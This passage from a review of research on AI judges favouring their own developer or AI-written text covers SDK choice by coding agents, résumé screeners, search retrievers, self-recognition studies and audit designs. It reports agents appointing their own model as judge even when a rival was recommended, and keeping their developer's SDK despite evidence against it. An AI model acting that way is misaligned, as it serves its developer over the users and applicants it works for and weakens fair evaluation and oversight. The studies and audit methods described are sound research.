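Across the three decisions, the models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with its true identity, rated a medical chatbot built on Claude as safer than one built on Gemini. The experiments with companies and decisions show that an identity can make a model favour the matching developer. They used only these two models, both now old, so they don't show how strong the effect is in current models.

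*The Quiet Bundling* found a similar difference in a newer model. The researchers had Claude Code and Codex write programs that needed an AI model, and recorded which company's software development kit (SDK) each agent chose to connect the program to a model. Claude Code chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost always. But when they ran Claude Code's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, through the API, it chose Anthropic's SDK only 22% of the time and OpenAI's in most runs.

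Given the 22%, most of Claude Code's preference seems to come from the software around the model, which includes a system prompt and a set of "skills", one of them for working with Anthropic's API. In its written reasoning, the model cited this skill as a reason to choose Anthropic. Part of Codex's preference may be the default choice of models in general, since another company's model also tends to choose OpenAI's SDK.

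A preference does less harm if the model drops it when given a good reason, so the researchers added made-up evidence that the rival's SDK was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's SDK, while Claude Code stayed with Anthropic's 88% of the time. Through the API, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's in only 16% of runs.

The agents also favoured their own developers when they had to choose a judge. In 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or examining a patent, the researchers asked them to design an evaluation system and appoint models to run it. When given no list of options, both agents almost always appointed their own model. Claude Code did so 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor, compared with 7% for the same model through the API. Anyone who lets a coding agent set up an evaluation can guard against this by specifying the judge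 or checking which one the agent chose.

However, removing a model's identity from the prompt doesn't always remove the preference. In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish simulated a company choosing an AI supplier. Four models read proposals from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Z.ai that were identical except for the supplier's name. Both OpenAI models chose OpenAI unusually often, even though the prompt didn't say who had made them. Training may have given these models a preference for the name, or they may have known who developed them without being told. Pinkowish also reports that telling a model who had developed it, whether truthfully or not, changed which supplier it recommended.

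The order of the proposals had a large effect too. GPT-5.4 mini chose the last supplier 40.2% of the time and the second 12.2%. Pinkowish rotated the order so that this wouldn't favour any one company. In another version, one supplier stated in its proposal that it would keep customers' data indefinitely and might share it. Moving such a clause from supplier to supplier is a practical way to test whether a model overlooks a serious fault when the fault is its developer's.

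Results from the API don't necessarily apply to a chatbot or coding agent built on the same model. An auditor should test the full product, with its real system prompt and tools, and repeat the test on the bare model. The difference between the two results shows how much the developer, or a customer building on the model, could reduce the preference without retraining the model.

The studies can't be used to rank companies by how much their models favour them, because they tested different model versions on different tasks. Google's models showed no favouritism in news stories and leaned slightly against Google in investment questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias in code. An auditor therefore has to test the specific model, product and kind of decision they care about.

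### Research proposals with a single author

A model that judges research methods may favour its own writing as well as its developer's ideas. One way to separate the two is to have a single model write every candidate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses this approach in a benchmark of how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, experienced researchers rated them, and models then predicted which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

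Because both proposals in a pair have the same author, a general preference for Claude's text can't favour either one, even when the judge is a Claude model. However, one proposal may still be more typical of Claude's writing than the other. When the judge scores proposals separately, a general preference for Claude's text may raise all the scores but shouldn't change their order.

A preference for Anthropic's approach to research could still affect the results. Baig and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic or in its Fellows Program, started from 93 proposals that people had written for that programme. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer a question that could have prompted each one, added questions of their own, and generated new proposals from both sets. Some proposals may therefore be closer than others to the kind of work Anthropic does, and their shared author doesn't prevent a Claude judge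 from favouring those.

The residual test could detect whether Claude models favour proposals that resemble Anthropic's work. People who don't know how the models voted would first mark which proposal in each pair is closer to Anthropic's published research. The auditor would then compare how often Claude models and other developers' models choose that proposal. In a hypothetical case where Claude models choose it in 65% of pairs and the others in 55%, the residual is 10 points. Human ratings of the proposals' quality would show whether the extra choices are deserved, provided the raters don't also favour work like Anthropic's.

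The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and only a large bias would show. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human preferences on 60% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. The researchers put human agreement at 77%. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of guessing, so most of their wrong choices probably reflect poor judgement of research rather than bias towards a developer.

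## Testing a screener that compares human-written and AI-written text

Baig and colleagues gave every candidate the same author, which stops a judge from favouring a particular writer. To measure how much a judge favours a writer, a tester instead keeps the content the same and changes the writer. This design suits screeners, which are judges that decide which applications, products or papers go forward. Screeners usually receive a mixture of texts by people and by several models.

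### Changing only the writer

A full test works as follows:

1. Collect texts that people wrote before chatbots were common, so that no AI help is hidden in them.
2. Have the screener's own model and at least two unrelated models rewrite each text without adding facts.
3. Check every rewrite against the original, and correct or discard those that add or drop claims.
4. Have the screener choose between each rewrite and the original, in both orders.
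5. Ask people the same question about the same pairs, without telling them who wrote what.
6. Repeat the screening with unrelated models.

In a hypothetical test, people choose the AI version in 55% of pairs, whichever model wrote it. The screener chooses unrelated models' versions in 78% of pairs and its own in 82%. The 23 points between 55% and 78% are a preference for AI-written text in general. Only the remaining 4 points could be self-preference, and they have another explanation if unrelated screeners also choose that model's versions 4 points more often.

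Rewriting is the weak point of the design. A model may make a clumsy text clearer, in which case a screener is right to choose the clearer version. The human choices help reveal when this has happened. A model may also add skills or praise that the writer never claimed. If a screener chooses the rewritten text because of these additions, its error is rewarding exaggeration rather than showing favouritism.

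### Résumés with new summaries

Xu and colleagues applied a version of this design to hiring. They started with 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written for the website LiveCareer before language models were widely used. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had a model write a new one, of 30 to 80 words, from the rest of the résumé. The same model then acted as the screener. It received only the original and new summaries, with no job description, and had to name the stronger candidate. The researchers randomised the order but presented each pair only once.

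Their basic measure is the percentage of pairs in which the screener chose its own summary minus the percentage in which it chose the applicant's. The difference was positive for eight of the nine models, ranging from 26 to 98 points. Xu and colleagues describe a difference of 98 points as the model being "98% more likely" to choose its own summary, which is easy to misread because the model chose its own summary in 99% of pairs and the applicant's in 1%.

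To separate this preference from quality, the researchers used a regression that adjusts for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The next table shows the remaining preference, calculated from the regression coefficients. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the models revised the applicant's own summary instead of writing a new one.

| Screener | Preference for a summary it wrote (points) | Preference for a summary it revised (points) |
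|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1 | −6 |

A preference of 82 points means the model chooses the AI summary 91 times out of 100 when the measured features are equal. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current screeners.

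In the first experiment, the two summaries described the same candidate but gave the screener different information. One applicant's summary mentioned a friendly attitude, an analytical mind and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4-turbo's replacement mentioned experience in education and healthcare, two languages and a university degree. These qualifications appeared elsewhere in the résumé, but the screener received only the summaries, so there was a good reason to choose the AI version. Adjusting for similarity to the full résumé would capture some of this difference, but the regression doesn't count the qualifications that each summary mentions. The adjustment also depends on few cases when a preference is extreme, since a model that picks its own summaries 99% of the time leaves only about 22 exceptions among 2,245 pairs.

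The revision experiment is therefore the better evidence. Xu and colleagues told the models to improve only the wording and keep every claim the same. The preference shrank for all the larger models but was still at least 47 points.

Even then, some revisions changed more than the wording. Llama-3.3-70B changed one applicant's "motivated to maintain customer satisfaction" to "delivering exceptional customer satisfaction", while GPT-4o changed very little. GPT-4o's preference fell by 33 points between the two experiments and Llama's by 10. One printed example can't establish that embellishment explains the difference, but an auditor could test this by having people mark the exaggerated revisions and analysing them separately.

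### The comparison with human readers

Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to judge pairs of summaries for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. Three people worked on each type of comparison, and each person judged 30 pairs. Their verdicts made it possible to calculate

P(screener picks its own, when its own is better) − P(screener picks the other, when the other is better)

In the notation used earlier for a judge's own answers, this equals LSP + ILSP − 1. A perfect screener scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and one that guesses scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Poor judging alone therefore doesn't look like bias on this measure, although it can with the DBG score.

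All three models consistently chose their own summary over the applicant's, even where people had judged the applicant's to be better. However, the people could read the whole résumé and judged which summary represented it more effectively, while the models saw only the summaries and judged which candidate was stronger. A modest summary can represent a career faithfully and still make the candidate look weaker. A repeat of the study should give people and models the same material and the same question.

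### Its own summaries against other models' summaries

Xu and colleagues call the preference in the table self-preference because each model compared its own text with a person's. But the models might have chosen any AI-written summary over the person's just as often. The comparisons between models are more informative on this point, and the next table converts their unadjusted results into choice rates.

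| Summaries compared | First model chooses its own | Second model chooses the first model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 64% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B | 85% | 53% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | 73% | 49% |

DeepSeek chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's even more often, so DeepSeek's result is not clear evidence of self-preference. In the other two comparisons, DeepSeek against Llama and GPT-4o against Llama, each model chose its own summaries more often than its rival chose them. However, Llama chose each side about half the time, so it may have had no clear preference, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o may have been right to prefer their own summaries to Llama's.

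After adjustment for measurable features of the text, DeepSeek still preferred its own summaries to Llama's by 16 points and to GPT-4o's by 12. GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own by 18 points, and Llama had no clear preference. With human verdicts as the reference, none of the three had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries, but the samples were too small to rule one out. For example, Llama's estimated preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's was 13 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 47.

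The pattern changed again with the revised summaries. Both models preferred Llama's revisions to GPT-4o's, Llama by 33 points and GPT-4o by 25, perhaps because Llama embellished more.

A screener's preference for its own summaries is about 80 points over human-written ones but at most 16 points over other models' new summaries. The study did not have screeners choose between a person's summary and one by an unrelated model, so it doesn't settle how much of the preference is specific to a screener's own text. If GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's summaries to people's by 82 points, none of its 82-point preference for its own summaries over people's would be specific to its own text.

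### The effect on shortlists

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-3.3-70B as the screener. In each run, they gave the screener two summaries for each of five candidates, one written by the candidate and one by the screener's model. The screener then chose four finalists from the ten summaries. A screener that ignored authorship would choose two human and two AI summaries on average. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations.

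In every occupation, candidates with an AI summary were more likely to reach the shortlist, by 23% to 60% when averaged over the three screeners. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automotive work. If these percentages are differences between selection rates, as they are elsewhere in the study, candidates with AI summaries filled about 2.6 of the four places at the low end and 3.5 at the high end.

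The simulation used newly written summaries, so some of the advantage may come from the extra facts they contained. It shows what an applicant might lose by writing without AI, but it included no summaries by other models, so it doesn't show the loss from using a different model from the employer's. Xu and colleagues warn that repeated hiring rounds could entrench the style of a dominant model. That would happen only if screeners favour one model's style, and the comparisons between models support this much less firmly than they support a preference for AI text over human text.

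### Two remedies for hiring

Xu and colleagues tested two changes that an employer could make without retraining a model. First, they instructed the screener to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. Second, they had Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B vote alongside the main screener and took the majority decision.

| Screener | Original preference (points) | With the instruction | With the panel |
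|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 (26% lower) | 30 (63% lower) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 (62% lower) | 23 (71% lower) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 (17% lower) | 29 (60% lower) |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but its effect varies a lot between models, so an employer would have to test it on the actual screener. Even with the instruction, a preference of at least 30 points remained in every case.

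The panel looks more effective, but much of its effect could come from adding noise. If the two small models guess, both vote against the main screener a quarter of the time and overrule it. A screener that picks its own summary with probability *p* then becomes a panel that picks it with probability

¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*) = ¼ + *p*/2

The preference is the probability of picking the AI summary minus the probability of picking the human one. This is 2*p* − 1 for the screener alone and *p* − ½ for the panel, which is half as much. Adding two coins to the panel would reduce GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 41, but it would also halve the screener's preference for the better candidate.

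Llama-3.2-1B was close to guessing, and the 3-billion-parameter version had only a weak preference. The measured reductions exceed one half, possibly because both small models tend to pick the summary in the same position and so outvote the main screener more often than independent guesses would. Xu and colleagues report how much preference remained but not how often the panel chose the better summary. An employer needs both figures, because choosing at random would remove the bias completely.

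### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested more kinds of choice. They collected descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Models wrote an alternative version of each text, and five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. The models were choosing between the items, not their descriptions, so a model that consistently chose the AI-described item was either treating the prose as evidence about the item or simply preferring that prose.

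Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same kinds of choice without knowing who had written the texts. The researchers attribute bias to the models only where the models chose the AI version more often than people did.

| Item | AI writer | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
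| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The evidence is strongest for products, where people usually preferred the human description and models usually preferred the AI one. For papers, people also liked GPT-4's abstracts, so part of the models' preference may be deserved.

The gap for papers is also smaller than it looks, because people could answer "no preference", which lowered the human percentages. In an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), people chose GPT-4's abstracts in 167 of 279 comparisons (60%), or 65% if the 24 "no preference" answers are excluded. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, excluding these answers raises the human figure only from 29% to 34%, still far below the models' 66%.

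The three sets also differ in how well the researchers kept the content fixed. For products, the models received a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, they received the full text without its abstract, and a word limit because the models' abstracts were otherwise two to three times longer than the originals. For films, they received only the title and year and had to write the plot from memory. The film comparison is the weakest of the three because the AI summaries could differ from the human ones in facts as well as style.

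Position bias may have hidden some of the preference for AI text, even though every pair appeared in both orders. GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item in 80% of cases, regardless of who wrote it, and the AI version in 90% of the rest. Its measured preference for AI text would be only 58%.

### Whether "self" is the right word

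The 2024 version also reports how often each model chose each writer's text, which allows a check for self-preference. The next table covers choices between an AI text and a human text. It compares how often a model chose its own text with how often six other models chose it on average. The average omits Qwen1.5-4B, which chose almost at random.

| AI text | Chosen by the model that wrote it | Chosen by other models |
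|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's product descriptions | 88% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5's product descriptions | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4's abstracts | 77% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5's abstracts | 52% | 60% |

GPT-4 preferred its own text to human text, but other models preferred GPT-4's text by about the same margin. GPT-3.5 chose its own product descriptions over human ones 74% of the time, and chose GPT-4's over human ones 89% of the time. Any preference it had for its own writing was therefore weaker than its preference for GPT-4's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* applied a residual test to the group's data and also found no clear self-preference.

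"Self-preference" is therefore the wrong name for most of what these experiments measured. It fits only if a screener chooses its own text more often than unrelated screeners choose that same text, after adjusting for how often each one chooses AI text in general. The difference affects what an employer or a shop should do. Switching to another company's model could help applicants who used a rival chatbot if the screener really favours its own text, but it would do little for people who write without AI if most models favour AI text.

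Even "preference for AI text" may be too broad a description, because models might be penalising signs of a human writer's class, nationality or ethnicity instead of rewarding AI style. Laurito and colleagues point out that human writing sometimes carries these signs and AI prose usually lacks them. An auditor could check whether the preference is stronger against some groups of human writers than others. Such a difference would matter a great deal in hiring. The five models in the 2025 study all date from 2024 or earlier, so these results also need repeating with current models.

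### Search systems that rank AI-written passages higher

A screener may never receive a human-written text if a search system has ranked it too low. Many search systems use a dense retriever, a model that converts the query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and scores each passage by how closely its vector matches the query's. Dense retrievers usually don't write text, so a preference for AI-written passages can't be self-preference in the strict sense.

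Dai and colleagues reported retrievers' preference for AI-written text in 2024 and named it source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the main result. They mixed human-written passages with Llama 2 rewrites meant to keep the same meaning, and measured how well four retrievers ranked the relevant passages from each source. All four ranked the AI versions higher, on both scientific claims and general questions.

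But all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries paired with relevant passages. When Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers without this kind of training, the preference was inconsistent. The next table gives the difference between the scores for human and AI passages in first place, as a percentage of their average. (The formula printed in the paper would give half these values.) Negative figures mean that AI passages did better.

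| Retriever | Scientific claims | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever before MS MARCO | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| Contriever after MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| E5 before MS MARCO | −117.2 | 51.0 |
| E5 after MS MARCO | −37.7 | −17.2 |

Contriever favoured human text before training and AI text afterwards. E5 made the same switch on general questions. On scientific claims, it already favoured AI text, and training weakened that preference. Training on AI-written passages also produced a strong preference for AI text.

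In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 70 pairings of retriever and dataset, though chance could explain some of the smaller differences. The other eight had mixed preferences, and one, BCE, favoured human text on 12 of the 14 datasets. The AI passages were often shorter than the human ones, but lengthening them didn't reverse the preference.

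Wang and colleagues earlier proposed that retrievers treat low perplexity, which AI text usually has, as a sign of relevance. Newer evidence suggests that perplexity matters less. Xion and Nejdl measured it with the trained retrievers and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as chance. Huang and colleagues measured it with a separate language model and found correlations with retrieval scores between −0.021 and −0.033. The direction fits the earlier explanation, but the correlations account for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

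Huang and colleagues propose that perplexity is one of several features that retrievers learn to use from their training data. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable and use slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and AI text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to score these features highly will favour AI text even without information about who wrote it.

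The researchers tested this by changing the irrelevant passages used in training. When these were passages marked as relevant to other queries, the relevant and irrelevant passages had similar style, and the average preference for AI text was 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they came from the wider collection, the preference was 0.109. The retrievers with the smaller preference were also less accurate, and the two sets of irrelevant passages differed in difficulty as well as style, so the researchers describe the training labels as a plausible contributor but not the only cause. They could also reduce the preference after training by removing the part of each passage's vector that separates AI text from human text.

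The experiments are recent, but the five retrievers that consistently favoured AI text date from 2020 to 2023, and Llama 2 wrote the main set of AI passages. Anyone auditing a screening system that begins with a search should test the search step separately on the paired texts. If that step keeps mostly AI versions, the shortlist will favour them even if the judge is fair.

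## Finding the cause: authorship, familiarity or a name

A test can show that a judge favours certain candidates without showing why. The cause determines which remedies can work. Hiding the candidates' names, for example, won't correct a judge that favours text it can easily predict.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have proposed five main explanations, and each predicts something different.

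| Explanation | What the judge would favour | When the preference would disappear |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises its own text | Its own text, however predictable | When it can't tell which text is its own |
| It finds the text easy to predict | Any text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it | When both texts are equally predictable |
| It shares the candidate's mistakes or standards | Answers like the one it would give, in any wording | When both answers make the same mistakes and meet the same standards |
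| It reacts to a stated name | Whatever carries the name, even falsely | When the names are hidden |
| It is unsure and guesses | Nothing in particular | When stand-in answers replace its own as a control |

These explanations overlap, and several can be true of the same judge. A model might recognise its own text by its low perplexity, and models with similar training data probably share a style and a set of mistakes. The stand-in test deals with guessing, but it doesn't by itself separate the other four.

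### Recognition and preference in news summaries

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from Panickssery and colleagues. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 each summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. The models wrote one-sentence summaries for XSUM and three or four short highlights per article for CNN/Daily Mail. The collections also supplied human summaries.

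Each model then received pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and was asked separately which one it had written and which one it preferred. Its recognition or preference score is the average probability it gave to its own summary across both orders of presentation, so 0.5 means no ability to recognise its own summaries or no preference for them.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a narrow set of examples. They used 500 articles to teach each model to identify its own summaries and kept the other 500 for testing. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They trained further copies to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. The table shows some of the results.

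| Model | CNN recognition | CNN preference | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.672 | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.481 | 0.431 | 0.535 | 0.582 |
| Llama 2 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.511 |
| GPT-3.5 trained on recognition, XSUM | 0.738 | 0.750 | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| GPT-3.5 trained on recognition, CNN | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.764 | 0.787 |
| GPT-3.5 trained on length, CNN | 0.169 | 0.188 | 0.574 | 0.572 |
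| GPT-3.5 trained on vowels, CNN | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.608 | 0.586 |

Training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries made it prefer them, even in the collection it hadn't trained on. The recognition and preference scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. The evidence comes mostly from GPT-3.5. The paper reports that Llama 2 also passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but its table lists recognition scores between 0.454 and 0.793 for Llama 2.

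The control models lie on the same line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as a sign that the fine-tuning procedure didn't create the link between recognition and preference. But the controls also suggest another explanation. The model trained to pick the longer CNN summary scored 0.169 for recognition and 0.188 for preference, apparently because its own summaries were usually shorter and it picked the longer one whichever question it was asked. If fine-tuning teaches a model one rule for choosing between two summaries, and the model applies that rule to both questions, its two scores will match whatever the rule is. The line would then reflect models answering both questions the same way, and wouldn't be evidence that recognition causes preference.

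The researchers tested one alternative explanation, that training for recognition had improved the summaries. It had not, as judges gave the retrained models' summaries an average of 0.46 against the originals. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's answers to the two questions correlated at 0.41 across individual XSUM pairs, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. But this correlation would also arise if the model claimed to have written whichever summary it thought was better.

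Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a causal link, not proof. They had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, and when other researchers later used proxies for quality, the apparent self-preference on these summaries disappeared.

### Recognition in newer models

Models commonly claim the better text as their own. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Most models easily recognised their own text when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. When models compared two texts, their recognition scores correlated strongly with how often they rated their own text as better, with the two measures sharing between 61% and 89% of their variation, depending on the kind of text. Davidson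 and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2024.

Quality probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers estimated how accurate each model would be against an opponent with the same rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and for 17 of them the 95% interval excluded chance. These figures may overstate recognition somewhat, because two models with the same overall rating can differ in quality on a particular task.

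Models do much worse when they see one text at a time. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Each model then classified every text, including those by the other models, as its own or not. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% a model would get by always answering "no". When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. For the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts.

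A judge could respond to features of its own style without connecting them to its own name, so self-preference doesn't require the harder task of naming the author. In one published example, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author because it thought GPT-5 hadn't been released yet. That reasoning doesn't show whether it found the style familiar.

St. Amand and colleagues also trained three smaller models to label their own text as theirs. When comparing pairs of texts, the trained models rated their own as better more often, by a median of 25 percentage points. Training could also make a model rank its own answers higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge ranks answers from several models. A habit learned for choosing between two texts is therefore a less likely explanation than it was for GPT-3.5. The experiment shows that making a judge more sensitive to its own style can increase self-preference,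 but not how much of an ordinary judge's self-preference comes from that sensitivity.

### Signals inside the model

If recognition causes preference, a model must have some internal signal that distinguishes its own text. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) looks for one in the chat version of Llama 3 8B. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, where the model had correctly identified both. They subtracted the average activations for the human texts from the average for the model's texts. This gave them a vector that they could add to the activations, or remove from them, while the model was running.

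At the right strength and in the right layers, adding the vector made the model label every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model label none as its own. Removing the vector altogether reduced the share of texts it labelled as its own from about 50% to under 30%. Adding the vector only while the model processed the text, and not while it answered, also changed which texts it labelled as its own, so the vector does more than push the model towards answering "yes".

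The model doesn't seem to recognise its own texts by their perplexity. In most of the collections, its texts had much lower perplexity than the human texts, but perplexity correlated only weakly (0.16 or less) with which texts it claimed as its own. In most comparisons, it would have identified its own texts more accurately by relying on perplexity alone. For this model at least, recognition and familiarity are separate explanations.

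However, the vector may represent the style of chatbots in general. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while unpleasant or highly technical texts had the opposite effect. Llama's summaries also differed in length from other writers', and the model had been using this as a clue. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from human text, but lost most of its ability to tell it from other chatbots' text. A signal like this would explain a preference for AI-written text better than a preference for the model's own text.

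Changing whether a model claims to have written a text also doesn't prove that the intervention affected its recognition of its own writing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a vector related to the model's uncertainty about the next token lowered the probability that it claimed a summary as its own from about 0.99 to 0.05, whether the model or a human had written the summary. Most of the effect came from activations outside the summary.

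These experiments concern claims of authorship, not preferences. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used a vector to change self-preference directly, but derived that vector from examples of biased and unbiased verdicts. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the signal for authorship causes the preference.

### Text that the judge finds easy to predict

A judge can favour its own text without recognising it. Models tend to write what they find probable, so a judge that favours predictable text will usually favour its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested this with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), in which people had compared answers from two models.

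They first measured self-preference using equal opportunity, a standard from fairness research that requires a classifier to identify deserving cases equally often in different groups. Treating the judge's own answers and other models' answers as the groups gives the same measure that Xu and colleagues used for résumés.

GPT-4 picked its own answer in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where people preferred it (0.945), but the other answer in only 118 of the 278 pairs where people preferred that one (0.425). The difference, 0.520, is GPT-4's bias, the highest of the eight judges.

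Mistakes in the human verdicts could explain much of this figure. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of pairs, so even a low error rate could make a large share of its recorded losses wrong. If 5% of the human verdicts were wrong, about 103 of the 278 losses would really be wins, and a judge that always picked the better answer would have a bias of about 0.36.

To test familiarity, the researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often people and judges picked each answer. Four of the six judges in this analysis (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For these four, the pattern was almost the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, so low perplexity seemed to matter and authorship seemed to add little.

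The researchers left GPT-4 out of this analysis because they couldn't obtain its perplexities, so the explanation remains untested for the judge with the strongest bias. The explanation also fails to predict the result for Oasst-pythia-12b. That model favoured predictable text, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers were, but it slightly undervalued its own answers, so something else must have outweighed familiarity.

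Comparing judges with people in the same group of pairs controls for some differences in quality, but not for other ways in which judges' preferences differ from people's. For example, longer answers may have lower perplexity because later tokens have more context. If judges also favour long answers more than people do, they will seem to favour predictable text even if predictability has no effect on their choices.

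### Predictability and family preference

Awuni and colleagues found a similar connection in family preference. They calculated the average log probability that each judge gave to the tokens in the first 400 characters of an answer. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

They then added this measure to a logistic regression that predicted the verdicts. The coefficient for sharing a family with the judge fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but was still statistically significant. Sharing a family now multiplied a candidate's odds of winning by 1.12 (e<sup>0.116</sup>), down from 1.35 (e<sup>0.299</sup>). A broader measure of how similar the texts were in style and meaning didn't predict the verdicts.

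As Awuni and colleagues point out, this drop doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because a common cause could produce the same drop. For example, two models in a family might have learned from the same human ratings, which rewarded numbered lists. Both would then write numbered lists, predict each other's lists well and give lists high marks as judges. Predictability would correlate with the verdicts, and controlling for it would shrink the family coefficient, even if making a text less predictable had no effect on the judge. Predictability may also reflect real quality.

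The percentage is also hard to interpret because adding a variable unrelated to family can change the family coefficient in a logistic regression. For example, sharing a family might raise the chance of winning from 50% to 75% on one type of request and from 10% to 25% on another, with each type making up half of the requests. The odds triple for both types, but over all requests the chance rises from 30% to 50%, and the odds rise only 2.33-fold. Adding the type of request to the regression would therefore raise the family coefficient from 0.85 to 1.10, even though the mix of types is the same for relatives and non-relatives.

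This distortion usually makes a coefficient larger, so it is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.299 to 0.116. The fall shows that family preference and predictability overlap a great deal. We don't yet know whether one causes the other, or which.

### Shared mistakes and standards

A judge may favour an answer simply because it would have given a similar one. Wataoka and colleagues give an example where a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies, such as stating its limitations first.

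Shared mistakes are easier to measure than shared standards. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. The models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

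Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of similarity. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

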